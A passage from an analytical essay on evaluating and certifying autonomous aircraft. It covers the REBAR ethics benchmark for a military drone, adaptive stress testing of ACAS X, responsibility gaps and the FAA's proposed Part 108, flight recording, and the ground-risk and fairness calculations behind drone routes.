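Each run receives a score and a confidence figure. Confidence here means the share of checks that the drone passed, not statistical certainty. In the developers' example, a drone that passes every check scores 30 with 100% confidence. In another run, it fails an easy observable, and its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls to 66%.

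These figures fit a simple rule:

score = lowest difficulty among the observables passed

confidence = observables passed ÷ observables checked

Suppose there are three observables with difficulties of 30, 50 and 70, where the 70 is an invented value:

| Run | Difficulty 30 | Difficulty 50 | Difficulty 70 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 3 ÷ 3 = 100% |
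| Second | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 2 ÷ 3 = 66% |

Failing the easiest check removes the 30, so 50 becomes the lowest value left.

A buyer therefore needs both numbers. One who looked only at scores would prefer the run with the failure, and one who looked only at confidence might choose a drone that had attempted nothing difficult. Multiplying the two numbers still ranks the flawed run higher, at 50 × 0.66 = 33 against 30 × 1.00 = 30 for the clean run. It would be safer to reject every system below a minimum confidence and compare scores only among the rest.

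### A drone that succeeded at everything except sparing bystanders

The developers tried REBAR on a simulated four-rotor drone that searches for military equipment such as a mobile radar. The drone receives an approximate location, flies there and sweeps the area in parallel lines. It marks an object after detecting it with enough confidence, viewing it from several angles and giving it the same label in consecutive images.

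The trial used 215 simulator configurations, which varied the direction of approach, the degree of concealment, and the density and closeness of civilians. These configurations produced 12 levels of difficulty, and the published scores cover eight. The drone did well at classifying civilians and enemies, detecting objects in general, and accomplishing its mission. However, its confidence was low for not marking targets near bystanders, even in the easier configurations. The developers concluded that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely.

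This finding is useful because a test of mission success alone would have missed the problem. It is less surprising than it looks, though, because none of the developers' listed conditions for marking an object concerns people nearby, so the benchmark probably detected a missing rule. A harder test would compare two drones that both try to protect bystanders, one more skilfully than the other. The developers tested only one simple agent, which they had built themselves, so it is not yet known whether REBAR could tell such drones apart.

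### What counts as ethically difficult

The developers' worked examples rate "ethical difficulty" by time of day, rain, fog and altitude. The trial added concealment and civilians. Civilians add a moral element, because a crowd close to the target puts more people at risk. Still, most of these factors make a scene harder to see, and three of the trial's five attributes concern recognising things. DARPA's stated aim, by contrast, was to learn how weapons reason about ethical situations rather than how well they detect objects, and its plans for the second year included changing rules of engagement and enemies who feign protected status.

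Including visibility makes some sense, because a careful pilot who cannot see who is below will hold back, and software that acts just as readily in fog shows poor judgement. But Fisher's forced landing could happen in clear daylight. Every weather rating would then be low, and the aircraft would still have to choose between the school, the animals and the road.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), another proposal for testing autonomous weapons in simulation, comes closer to that kind of difficulty. It has two families of scenarios. One gives more weight to protecting the weapon's own side, and the other is more ethically complex, so the weapon is less likely to engage.

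REBAR's principles are also specific to one defence department. ASIMOV treats adherence to the commander's intent as central, but an air taxi has no military commander. Military policy can also change. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January 2026 apparently dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The developers designed REBAR to accommodate changing legal requirements, but this means a drone's score could rise after a policy change even if its behaviour stayed the same.

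Adapting the benchmark to civil aviation would take considerable work. Its developers say that the breakdown into observables and the writing of programs to read the logs are highly labour-intensive. The work needs people who understand both robotics and the relevant field. Generative AI might eventually do some of it, but keeping its output accurate remains difficult. Simulation also cannot measure some important properties, such as whether a physical kill switch works.

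### Searching for failures

A benchmark that samples its scenarios will mostly find common failures, and it may miss a rare one that ten thousand ordinary flights never trigger. Engineers therefore also use search algorithms designed to find failures.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied such a search to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of an imminent collision and tells them to climb or descend. Their simulator contained two or three aircraft with the system on board. The search algorithm controlled the random parts of the simulation, mainly how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. It earned a reward for each encounter:

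- For every step, it received the logarithm of how likely that step was.
- If the encounter ended in a near mid-air collision, it received a large bonus. This means that two aircraft came within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically.
- If the encounter ended without one, it lost points in proportion to the closest distance between the aircraft.

The logarithms steer the search towards plausible failures. In base 10, two steps with probabilities of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 contribute −1 and −2, which add up to −3, the logarithm of their combined probability of 1 in 1,000. The algorithm therefore receives a lower reward for a crash that requires a bizarre manoeuvre than for one that requires an ordinary manoeuvre. The distance penalty lets the algorithm measure its progress towards a failure before it has found one.

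The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found none. In some cases the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot climbed or descended towards the other aircraft. In one three-aircraft encounter, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three got the same instruction and converged without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew about this problem and was working on it.

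A rate of 18 in 100 does not measure how often ACAS X fails in service, because the encounters started from situations likely to end badly and the search made them worse. Ordinary sampling is better for estimating frequency. Across several large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54% compared with its predecessor, TCAS.

Lee and colleagues also ran the two systems side by side and searched for cases where only one failed. They kept the ten most promising encounters from each of 2,700 starting situations, 27,000 in total. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these. When they reversed the search, TCAS alone failed in 39. They reported their findings to the ACAS X developers, which contributed to the system's certification case. The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

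Some of the failures also involved a value judgement. ACAS X could prevent more collisions after sudden manoeuvres by warning pilots earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary warnings. Someone had to decide how many more of these warnings to accept for a small reduction in risk.

The same search could look for ethical failures if the engineers replaced the near-collision with another event, such as marking a target beside a civilian. The distance between the target and the civilian would then guide the search. There is no such obvious measure for a landing beside a school when an empty road is within reach. The engineers might use the number of people put at risk, but they would have to decide how to count animals and property. To tell likely failures from far-fetched ones, they would also need a model of how people move on the ground.

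*SPHINX* (2026) describes how work on self-driving cars has moved from such searches to language models that turn a written description into a simulation, and most recently to generators designed to produce difficult cases. With the language models, a member of the public could describe a situation they fear in plain words, and engineers could simulate it.

### What a civil benchmark would need

Collision avoidance is the closest civil precedent, because authorities have already relied partly on simulated evidence to approve systems that choose manoeuvres. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of these systems obtained realistic scenarios. They took nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States and fitted a statistical model of how aircraft behave near one another. The model can generate millions of new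 encounters in realistic proportions.

A benchmark for forced landings would need similar data on where people are at different times of day, which faults occur and which sites are usually within reach. There may be too little data for new types of aircraft, and Katz and colleagues note that developers then have to rely on expert knowledge. An authority would also have to add rare dilemmas by hand, since a model of ordinary traffic would almost never produce them.

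Those choices should be open to inspection. *AutonomyLens* (2026) proposes writing each scenario as a structured document that people can review and revise. The document describes the aircraft's task, its surroundings, the other people and vehicles, and the stresses on the system, such as gusts or trees that block the camera. A language model may draft the document, but a person has to check it. *UAVBench* (2025) offers an open set of drone flight scenarios written by language models, each with a risk score and a safety category. These labels can help sort scenarios by danger, but an authority would still have to state which outcomes are acceptable.

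Setting a pass mark also requires something to compare an ethical score with. In collision avoidance, the usual measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about eight when one of the two aircraft carries it, or a ratio of about 0.125. For forced landings, the software could be compared with competent pilots. If pilots endangered bystanders in 40 of 1,000 simulated landings and the software did so in 10, the ratio would be 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. That would be an improvement, but the ratio would not show whether the same people bore the risk each time.

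REBAR's trial also shows why one overall score would be unwise. Its drone scored well on four of the five attributes and unacceptably on the fifth, so an average could have hidden the danger to bystanders. A civil authority could instead set a separate minimum score for each attribute that protects people.

One run per scenario would not be enough either. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) studied about 5,000 simulated flights by drones using a popular open-source autopilot. A drone could pass a scenario in one run and fail it in another because the software, sensors and simulator all have random elements. In four tests that differed only slightly in the position of one obstacle, the drone flew past safely in one, hesitated but stayed safe in another, came too close in a third and crashed in the fourth.

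The number of runs also limits what a perfect record can show. If a system passes 300 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, by the usual 95% bound of 3 ÷ 300. Katz and colleagues point out that ordinary sampling would require billions of simulations for a failure as rare as one in a billion. Testers can reduce that number by generating dangerous cases more often, then adjusting the estimated failure rate to account for it. These methods don't establish whether the results carry over to real flight.

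The tester should be independent of the manufacturer. DARPA's plan assigns testing to a government team, and outside groups have often evaluated collision avoidance systems before the standards committees agreed to them. An ethical test might need more access than usual. DARPA wants testers to see the intermediate steps in a system's reasoning, as well as its final decisions, through what it calls "test ports". Without them, a tester may be unable to tell whether a drone avoided a crowd because its software took the crowd into account or by luck. Manufacturers might resist opening their software this way, and a large neural network may have no intermediate step that a person can interpret.

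Companies will also design for whatever the benchmark measures. The developers of ACAS X spent 15 months alternately testing the system in simulation and adjusting it. This was good engineering because the measures tracked things that mattered, such as near-collisions and unnecessary alerts. With a poorer measure, the same process would produce an aircraft that scores well on the test but doesn't necessarily behave well in flight. A company judged only on REBAR's score would also have a reason to fail the easy checks.

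A common precaution is to keep the test cases separate from the material used in development. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which presents a different robot benchmark also called ASIMOV, does this with its sets of questions and images. In aviation, an authority could publish the principles and pass marks but keep the scenarios secret. DARPA's goal of compactness makes this harder, since a benchmark with fewer inputs takes less work to run but is easier to memorize. Adaptive stress testing would offer better protection if the authority ran it on the finished software, because the company would have no fixed list of scenarios to prepare for.

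## The case for keeping accountability with people and organisations

Some people argue that the main task is to make sure a person or an organisation is accountable for what an autonomous aircraft does, because no certificate can make the machine itself accountable. An aircraft with an excellent benchmark score might still land beside a full school, and the parents would want an explanation from someone responsible for it.

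A committee of the standards body ASTM sets out this position for aviation in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control in the Age of Increasingly Autonomous Flight*, by Blanks, Cook and colleagues. The paper would let people delegate decisions and tasks to automation, but accountability "must ultimately reside with a human or human-based organizational entity". The FAA takes the same view. But there may be nobody who deserves to answer for what the machine did.

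### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines. It is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. A manual passes control of a machine from the manufacturer to the owner by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns the house down with a candle that works normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because buyers have no reason to expect it.

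Learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, remembers how hard each stretch was, and uses those memories to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sensible and correctly written, and that the decision depended on experience the rover gathered after it landed. Neither had enough control over the decision, so blaming either would be unjust.

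Programmers' control over software weakens by degrees, from hand-written code to systems that keep learning in service. Programmers can inspect and correct every line of hand-written code. They find it harder to follow how a system of explicit rules will run, but they can still read the rules. They can judge a neural network only by testing it, and a network that keeps learning in service changes while they test it. Matthias adds that a system that keeps learning has to make mistakes to learn, so its maker cannot promise to remove them.

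*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime, and considers the designers, the commanding officer and the machine. In a passage quoted by Danaher (2017) in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Sparrow argues that more autonomy makes it less proper to hold the designers responsible, and that nobody can punish a machine. The officer could take the blame, but sometimes for actions he or she could not control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

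The argument is weaker for civil aircraft, partly because the learned software that authorities hope to approve first is frozen before it flies. Unlike the rover, it cannot learn new behaviour after its last test. A rule-based agent like the one from Liverpool is easier still to inspect, because an examiner can read its ranking of harms. The size of the responsibility gap therefore depends partly on what designers build and authorities accept, although Matthias thought society needed learning machines for its more complicated tasks.

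Foresight is also less of a problem than Matthias suggests. He dismisses statistics because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But aviation has held companies to statistical promises for decades. A manufacturer that knows its landing software misreads one field in 10,000 can foresee that it will misread some field, though not which one, and it sells the software anyway. It is fair to hold somebody accountable for that decision, even if it would be unfair to blame anyone for the particular error.

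### Answering without being at fault

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, and this agreement may be the person's only link to what happens. The proposal partly answers Sparrow's complaint about the officer, because the officer has now consented. An airline's chief executive could sign a similar agreement before pilotless flights began. Consent would not make the executive guilty of anything, and grieving parents might feel that the company had only given them someone who had volunteered to take the blame. The agreement would probably do more good before it was signed, because anyone who must answer for every landing has a strong reason to ask awkward questions first.

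In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that responsibility for autonomous weapons should be shared among people at different levels of the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility this way. Airlines have a similar structure, in which directors and chief pilots approve procedures, and dispatchers and pilots carry them out. But the responsibilities have to be assigned before an accident. If nobody has settled who checks the ranking of landing sites, the manufacturer that wrote it and the airline that accepted it can blame each other.

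People in aviation also answer for things simply because of the post they hold. European rules require an airline to name an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that its activities are funded and meet the requirements. That manager has to answer for a badly maintained engine even if other people did the maintenance.

The case is stronger for accountability than for blame. An organisation can explain a decision, compensate people and change its software even if no one was culpable. That will not satisfy someone who believes, with Sparrow, that somebody must be to blame for a wrongful killing. This requirement seems too strong for civil accidents, since some aviation accidents have always been nobody's fault. Matthias himself notes that society spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

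### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system, who often had very little control over what happened, may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew to fly by hand.

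Matthias and Sparrow fear that nobody can fairly be blamed, while Elish fears that somebody convenient will be blamed anyway. Both fears can be justified in the same accident. Suppose a remote pilot is watching ten aircraft when one raises an alert four seconds before it hits a power line. The pilot has no real chance to prevent the collision, but the company's manual may still give the pilot the final decision, and the pilot's name is on the duty roster. Keeping a human "in command" can therefore make accountability look complete while assigning it to the person least able to change the outcome.

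### Who has which duty

Blanks and colleagues describe how US rules divide the work. The operator, usually a company, has what the rules call operational control, the authority to start, conduct and end a flight. It exercises this through people. Most of its duties survive the loss of a pilot, but two do not have an obvious new holder:

| Duty | Who has it today | If no pilot decides |
|---|---|---|
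| Design and test the aircraft and state its limits | Manufacturer | The manufacturer keeps it, and its software now also makes operational decisions |
| Decide when, where and how to fly; write procedures; train staff | Operator | The operator keeps it, but must be able to make the software follow its procedures |
| Maintain the aircraft | Maintenance staff or an outside firm, with the operator still accountable | Unchanged for the hardware; somebody must also manage software updates |
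| Control the aircraft in flight | Pilot on board or remote pilot | Software does the task, and the operator would probably answer for it |
| Decide that an emergency justifies breaking a rule | Pilot in command | No clear holder |
| Explain that decision afterwards | Pilot in command | No clear holder |

Organisations and their ground staff already have some emergency powers under FAA's *Title 14*, the US aviation regulations. In an emergency, a charter or commuter operator may itself depart from certain rules on equipment and minimum weather. Anyone who uses these powers must report to the authority within ten working days. The airline rules also provide for emergencies in which the FAA expects a dispatcher to decide at once. Blanks and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they say that current rules let only the pilot in command, and not the operator as a whole, break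 rules during a flight. However, a dispatcher who uses emergency powers is at least aware of the emergency at the time.

Blanks and colleagues suggest one way to replace the pilot's judgement. The operator could write contingency actions in advance, including some that break the ordinary rules, and the regulator could approve them along with the operator's other procedures. For the drone that must either cross a geofence or crash among people, the instruction might be to cross whenever the forbidden area is empty. The operator would then have made the decision itself, perhaps months before the flight, and could explain it afterwards.

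Under this solution, a regulator that approves the instruction also approves an ethical ranking, so it still needs some way to judge rankings. The instruction also covers only emergencies that somebody anticipated, while the pilot's power is most useful in emergencies that nobody did.

### Part 108 and the responsible company

The FAA has gone furthest towards rearranging these duties in Part 108, its proposed drone rule. While drafting the rule, the agency described it in its slides *UAV/UAS Commercial Operations and Authorizations* as an "organizational responsibility model" for operators and manufacturers. The published proposal, as DroneXL quotes it, would move certain duties "from individuals to organizations".

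The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two roles at companies that hold the full operating certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators would oversee flights and intervene if necessary. DroneXL reports that a coordinator would need only five hours' recent experience on that model of aircraft and might watch several aircraft at once. It also reads the proposal as requiring a coordinator only where the manufacturer's instructions call for one. If that is right, some drones could fly with nobody watching them.

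Coordinators would have limited means of intervening, because the proposal rules out sticks, pedals and joysticks and permits only simple commands such as a change of height, speed or heading. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry groups and many operators objected that this effectively excludes traditional piloting. A coordinator who has to keep the flight safe but cannot fly the aircraft directly could easily become the crumple zone Elish describes.

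The corporate model should give coordinators some protection, because the company has the main duty. It protects the supervisor less, because the proposal makes the supervisor the "final authority" on the safe operation of every aircraft in the fleet. Undue blame may simply shift from coordinators to the supervisor. The FAA would have no pilot's licence to suspend after a serious mistake and would depend more on action against the company's permit or certificate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the proposal uses "operator" inconsistently, making it unclear which people and departments in a large company are bound by the duties.

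Part 108 would also put a new duty on some pilots outside the company. Drones must currently give way to all other aircraft. Ryan explains that under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to the drone, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The pilot of an old aeroplane without broadcasting equipment could then be at fault for failing to avoid a small drone that is very hard to see.

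These details may have changed. The FAA reopened comments on the right-of-way provisions in January 2026 and missed an executive order's early-April deadline. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) had calculated that deadline from the proposal's date. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 10 July. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that the rule's substance was not yet public. The review was still going on in early December.

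### What the aircraft has to record

A company can explain a landing only if it knows why the aircraft chose the site. The flight path alone will not reveal this. Suppose the aircraft in Fisher's forced landing comes down in the car park beside the school. At least three quite different failures could produce nearly the same path:

| What a full record would show | What went wrong | Who has to explain it |
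|---|---|---|
| The camera reported an empty car park | Perception | The manufacturer, or the maintainer if the lens was dirty |
| The camera reported people, and the software still preferred the car park to the road | The ranking of harms | Whoever wrote the ranking and whoever approved it |
| The software chose the road, but the aircraft could not reach it | Flight controls, or a wrong estimate of range | The manufacturer or the maintainer |

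A useful record would include the sensor data, the sites the software evaluated, the harm it predicted at each, and the site it chose. It would also identify the exact version of the software and of the ranking, so that investigators could rerun the program on the same images and check whether it made the same choice. If the system goes on learning in service, the record would also have to preserve its state at the time of the choice, because investigators would otherwise be testing a system that had since changed.

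The FAA's summary of Part 108 describes much less demanding requirements. Operators would record each flight's time, purpose, path, altitudes, landing place and assigned staff. They would also have to report unplanned landings, losses of control and damage above $500. From this information, the FAA would learn that a drone had come down in a car park, but not what the drone had detected or which other sites its software had rejected. The summary gives only highlights, so the full rule may require more.

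IEEE 7001, a standard the engineers' association approved in 2021, offers a way to specify how transparent an autonomous aircraft must be. It sets out levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 separately for users, the public, certifiers, investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, because their needs differ. A passer-by may need to know only that a drone is autonomous, while an accident investigator needs its logs. An aviation authority could therefore demand a high level for investigators and a lower one for the public. However, the standard is general and voluntary, so drone companies don't have to meet it unless an authority or customer requires it.

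Developers can produce some of the explanation before the aircraft flies. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) considers a drone above a full football stadium with a few seconds of battery left. It can crash into the crowd or climb and hit a small passenger aircraft. The developers use a model checker to step through such a dilemma and see which actions the drone may take and why it would select one. This helps engineers design the drone, but an investigator needs the same account of a real flight, with that day's sensor readings.

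When a neural network labels an image, a recorder can log the image and the label, but not a readable reason for the label. If a rule-based agent chose the site, that part of the record would at least be readable.

Accountability also depends on access to the data, which the company that may be at fault will usually hold. The privacy group EPIC asked for openness about crashes and losses of control under Part 108, so that agencies and the public could hold operators to account.

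### Accountable in name only

The most damaging objection is that a named manager may be no more able than anyone else to predict what the aircraft will do. Blanks and colleagues recognise this danger, and write that operators who are to answer for the software's decisions need a way to oversee and guide it, some view of how it decides, and an understanding of how changing its settings will alter its behaviour.

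Blanks and colleagues compare this with maintenance, where an airline stays accountable for work it buys from an outside firm. But an airline can check a repair against the manual and change firms if the work is poor, whereas it may have no way to inspect how a purchased program ranks landing sites. Under Part 108 as proposed, the manufacturer would hold the compliance and test data, and its instructions would determine whether anyone had to watch the flight. A small delivery company could therefore be held accountable for choices it did not make or see.

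Requiring a supervisor to predict the drones' choices may be asking too much, though. Suppose a supervisor runs 200 drones that each make 20 flights a day, and one flight in 10,000 ends in a forced choice between bad landing sites. The fleet would face about 146 such choices a year. The supervisor could not foresee these choices or intervene in them, but could read the record of every one. If the drones kept choosing sites too close to people, the supervisor could demand a different ranking of sites and ground the fleet until the manufacturer supplied it.

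This kind of accountability is real, but it applies to a policy and comes too late for anyone hurt in the first bad landing. It also requires that supervisors can see the records and can ground the fleet without being dismissed. A job title alone does not guarantee either, and a supervisor who lacks one of them can be blamed for failures without having the powers needed to prevent them.

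## Whether a safety target settles who bears the risk

A supervisor reviewing a year of forced landings might find that the fleet met its safety target but that most of the aircraft came down in the same few streets. People who want authorities to certify only safety can reply that the target already protects those streets, but that depends on what the target measures.

### How engineers calculate the risk on the ground

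The usual calculation multiplies five quantities:

expected deaths per flight hour = λ × A × ρ × E × F

- **λ** is the number of crashes per flight hour.
- **A** is the area the aircraft strikes.
- **ρ** is the number of people per unit of area.
- **E** is the share of those people who have no shelter.
- **F** is the chance that the impact kills an unsheltered person within the area.

*Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (2022) supplies some of these figures for an imaginary 1.1 kg drone flying 30 metres above a commercial district of Seoul. It assumes 30.23 failures per million flight hours and a fatality rate of 8–10%. Suppose also that the drone strikes one square metre, that everyone is outdoors, and that the district holds 20,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.02 per square metre. With a fatality rate of 9%, the result is:

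0.00003023 × 1 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.09 ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻⁸

The risk from this flight is about one death in 18 million flight hours. The Seoul study would restrict airspace where the risk exceeds 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million), so the flight is acceptable. If lunchtime crowds double the population density, the risk rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and the same airspace becomes restricted. The study uses data on where people are at a given time, whereas EASA's shared population maps have so far given drone operators a single figure for each area. Later releases may add layers for different times.

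### How SORA uses population density

European drone operators rarely do this multiplication themselves. For flights that are too risky for the basic rules but do not need full certification, many use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. Australia and Canada also recognise it (del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov, *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models*, 2025). The European version, in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), has a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, which EASA considers no worse than the risk from crewed aviation. It does not cover aircraft that carry people.

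An operator works out the ground risk roughly as follows:

1. **Footprint.** The operator maps the area of the flight, plus a margin where the drone could come down after a loss of control.
2. **Density.** The operator finds the most densely populated part of that footprint.
3. **Class.** A table converts the density and the drone's size and speed into a risk class. For a drone up to 3 metres across, the class is 4 below 50 people per square kilometre, 5 below 500, 6 below 5,000 and 7 below 50,000.
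4. **Precautions.** The operator subtracts points for measures such as a parachute, or for evidence that most people below will be indoors. One point usually represents a tenfold reduction in risk.
5. **Evidence.** The final class, combined with the risk of a mid-air collision, gives one of six assurance levels. At the lowest three, the authority may accept the designer's own statement of compliance. The fourth requires EASA to verify the design, and the top two require a type certificate.

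The UK's Civil Aviation Authority warns in *Determining Population Density* (2026) that an inaccurate density can lead to disproportionate precautions. Cernan, Denele and Markert, in *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, show how easily this happens. One house with four residents gives a density of 4 people per square kilometre on a map with one-kilometre squares. On the 200-metre squares that SORA suggests for low flights, the same house gives 4 ÷ 0.04 = 100 people per square kilometre. The class for the 3-metre drone rises from 3 to 5, even though the number of residents is unchanged.

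Operators used to average the population density along a route. Cernan and colleagues report that JARUS considers averages better suited to crewed aviation, where passengers are exposed for the whole flight, than to individuals on the ground. Using the highest density instead benefits people in a crowded street because it stops an operator from offsetting that street with miles of empty fields.

Population density measures how many people a crash could hit, not how often each of them is at risk. An operator who moves a route from a town to a hamlet gets a lower risk class, and expected deaths probably fall, but the risk to each resident of the hamlet rises. The credit for shelter has a similar weakness, because it depends on most people being indoors and a street trader or builder who works outside all day is not sheltered.

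### Two routes with the same total

Suppose a company can choose between two delivery routes:

| | Over the town | Over the village |
|---|---|---|
| Residents under the route | 100,000 | 100 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Risk to each resident per year | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The totals could match if, for example, the village lay beside the depot and far more flights passed over it. Both routes would then get the same result against a target for total deaths, even though each villager bears 1,000 times the risk of each town resident. A cap on individual risk would allow the town route but not the village route if it were set at one in a million per year, the limit the Netherlands uses around airports and hazardous plants. Each town resident's risk is a hundredth of that limit, and each villager's is ten times the limit.

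A cap on individual risk is not enough by itself, because it does not limit total deaths. If the cap were one in a million per year, a service that exposed 10 million people to exactly that risk would comply and still kill about ten people a year. Regulators therefore need to limit both total and individual risk.

Blom and Jiang (2021), in *Safety risk posed to persons on the ground by commercial UAS-based services*, found the same problem within a single delivery service. They modelled drones flying straight out and back from a depot to customers within 3.1 kilometres. The drones only just met a target of 0.76 deaths per 10 million flight hours, based on the record of commercial aircraft. That target limits the risk per flight hour but not the number of hours flown, and every flight passes close to the depot. Once deliveries exceeded about 0.8 parcels per resident per year, the risk to people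 living just over 100 metres from the depot exceeded the one-in-a-million limit.

An estimate for Paris that Blom and Jiang cite implies about 13 drone deliveries per person per year. At 10 deliveries per person, 19.5% of residents in the model were above the limit, and 0.2% were above one in 100,000. At 100 deliveries, everyone was above the limit.

SORA's target of one death per million hours is about 13 times looser. By the same formula, drones that only just met it would reach the individual limit at about 0.06 parcels per person per year, or one parcel every 16 years. Real drones may do better than the target, since EASA intends SORA's assumptions to be conservative. The individual figures are also for someone who is permanently outdoors at one spot, so they overstate the danger to most residents. Even so, in this model, drones can meet a safety target per flight hour and still expose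 the neighbours to an unacceptable risk.

A defender of the safety-only position can adopt the cap on individual risk, since it is a safety rule. Safety targets can therefore protect the most exposed people, but only if they explicitly include that protection.

### Fairness measures that conflict

People who call a distribution of risk unfair may have different standards in mind:

- **Equal individual risk:** everyone under the flight paths has the same yearly chance of being killed.
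- **Protection of the worst off:** the best plan is the one that leaves the most exposed person safest. Economists call this maximin.
- **Equal error rates:** the aircraft's detector overlooks people in different groups equally often.
- **Fair shares:** operators or neighbourhoods get comparable access to the airspace and comparable delays.

Equalising risk and protecting the worst off can favour different plans. Suppose one plan exposes two districts to risks of 2 and 6 in 10 million, while another exposes both to 7 in 10 million. The second plan is equal but worse for both districts, so a planner who protects the worst off would choose the first.

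Protecting the people at highest risk can in turn increase expected deaths. Suppose the company could reduce the risk to the village only by taking a longer route over the town, exposing each of the town's 100,000 residents to an annual risk of 1 in 2 million. The highest individual risk would fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 million, but expected deaths would rise from 0.001 to 0.05 a year, or from one every 1,000 years to one every 20. Some people would accept that increase for the villagers' sake, and others would call it indefensible.

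The Dutch and British limits on large accidents also differ in how quickly they tighten as the number of deaths rises. Both cap the yearly probability that an installation kills *n* or more people at C ÷ nᵅ, where C is a constant. Blom and Jiang give α as 1 in the United Kingdom and 2 in the Netherlands. The limit for ten or more deaths is therefore a tenth of the limit for one or more deaths under the British approach, and a hundredth under the Dutch one.

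### Noise and delay in simulated traffic

Most people under a drone route will never be in a crash, but they will hear the aircraft. *Noise-Aware and Equitable Urban Air Traffic Management* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) simulates an hour of air taxi traffic in Austin, Texas, using real background noise data for 292 neighbourhoods and an invented network of 19 landing sites with 62 pairs of origins and destinations.

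When the software served as much demand as possible, more than 35 of the 62 pairs had all their demand met and 10 had none met. Under an egalitarian rule, every pair had between 45% and 60% of its demand met. At about the same level of service, minimising overall noise annoyance left some central neighbourhoods with extremely high annoyance, while the egalitarian rule spread it much more evenly.

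Gao and colleagues combine efficiency and fairness with a threshold. Gains count in full until a neighbourhood is a set amount better off than the worst-placed one, and further gains don't count. With a threshold of 20 points, if the worst-placed neighbourhood scores 40, one that scores 90 counts as 60. A low threshold makes the software give more priority to the worst off, while a high one makes it mostly maximise the average. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much efficiency the city gives up for fairness.

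Another choice in the model is to count only the amount by which aircraft noise exceeds a neighbourhood's existing noise. If air taxis produce 60 decibels, the model counts an increase of 15 for a suburb with a background of 45 decibels. It counts none for a district beside a motorway with a background of 65, although the combined noise there rises by about 1.2 decibels. The reasoning is that residents will not notice aircraft quieter than the traffic. But flights over places that are already noisy then add least to the measured noise, and residents there could fairly object to being given more noise because they already have a lot.

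Reducing delay can also make it less evenly shared. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) measures how evenly departure delays fall across sectors of airspace, using the Gini index, which is 0 when all sectors have equal delay and approaches 1 when one has nearly all of it. In the simulations, an extra step that reduced delay without overloading any sector raised the index from about 0.58 to 0.74. Ordinary first-come, first-served scheduling had an index of about 0.71, so it was hardly fairer than the method with the extra step.

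First come, first served can also favour some companies. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) describes earlier work in which delays differed between drone fleets depending on when they filed their flight plans. A parcel company with a fixed timetable could file earlier than a service that carries blood samples on demand. *FairFly* (2020), a system for sharing airspace between drone operators, offers three definitions of fairness, one of which gives privileged operators priority. That would help the blood-sample service if whoever chose the privileged operators included it.

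Much of this research compares companies with each other. *Alpha-Fair Routing in Urban Air Mobility with Risk-Aware Constraints* (2023) criticises that focus and instead compares the communities that want flights. Its method served communities more evenly than a method that maximised the total demand served. Neither comparison includes people who live under the route but don't want flights.

### People the camera overlooks

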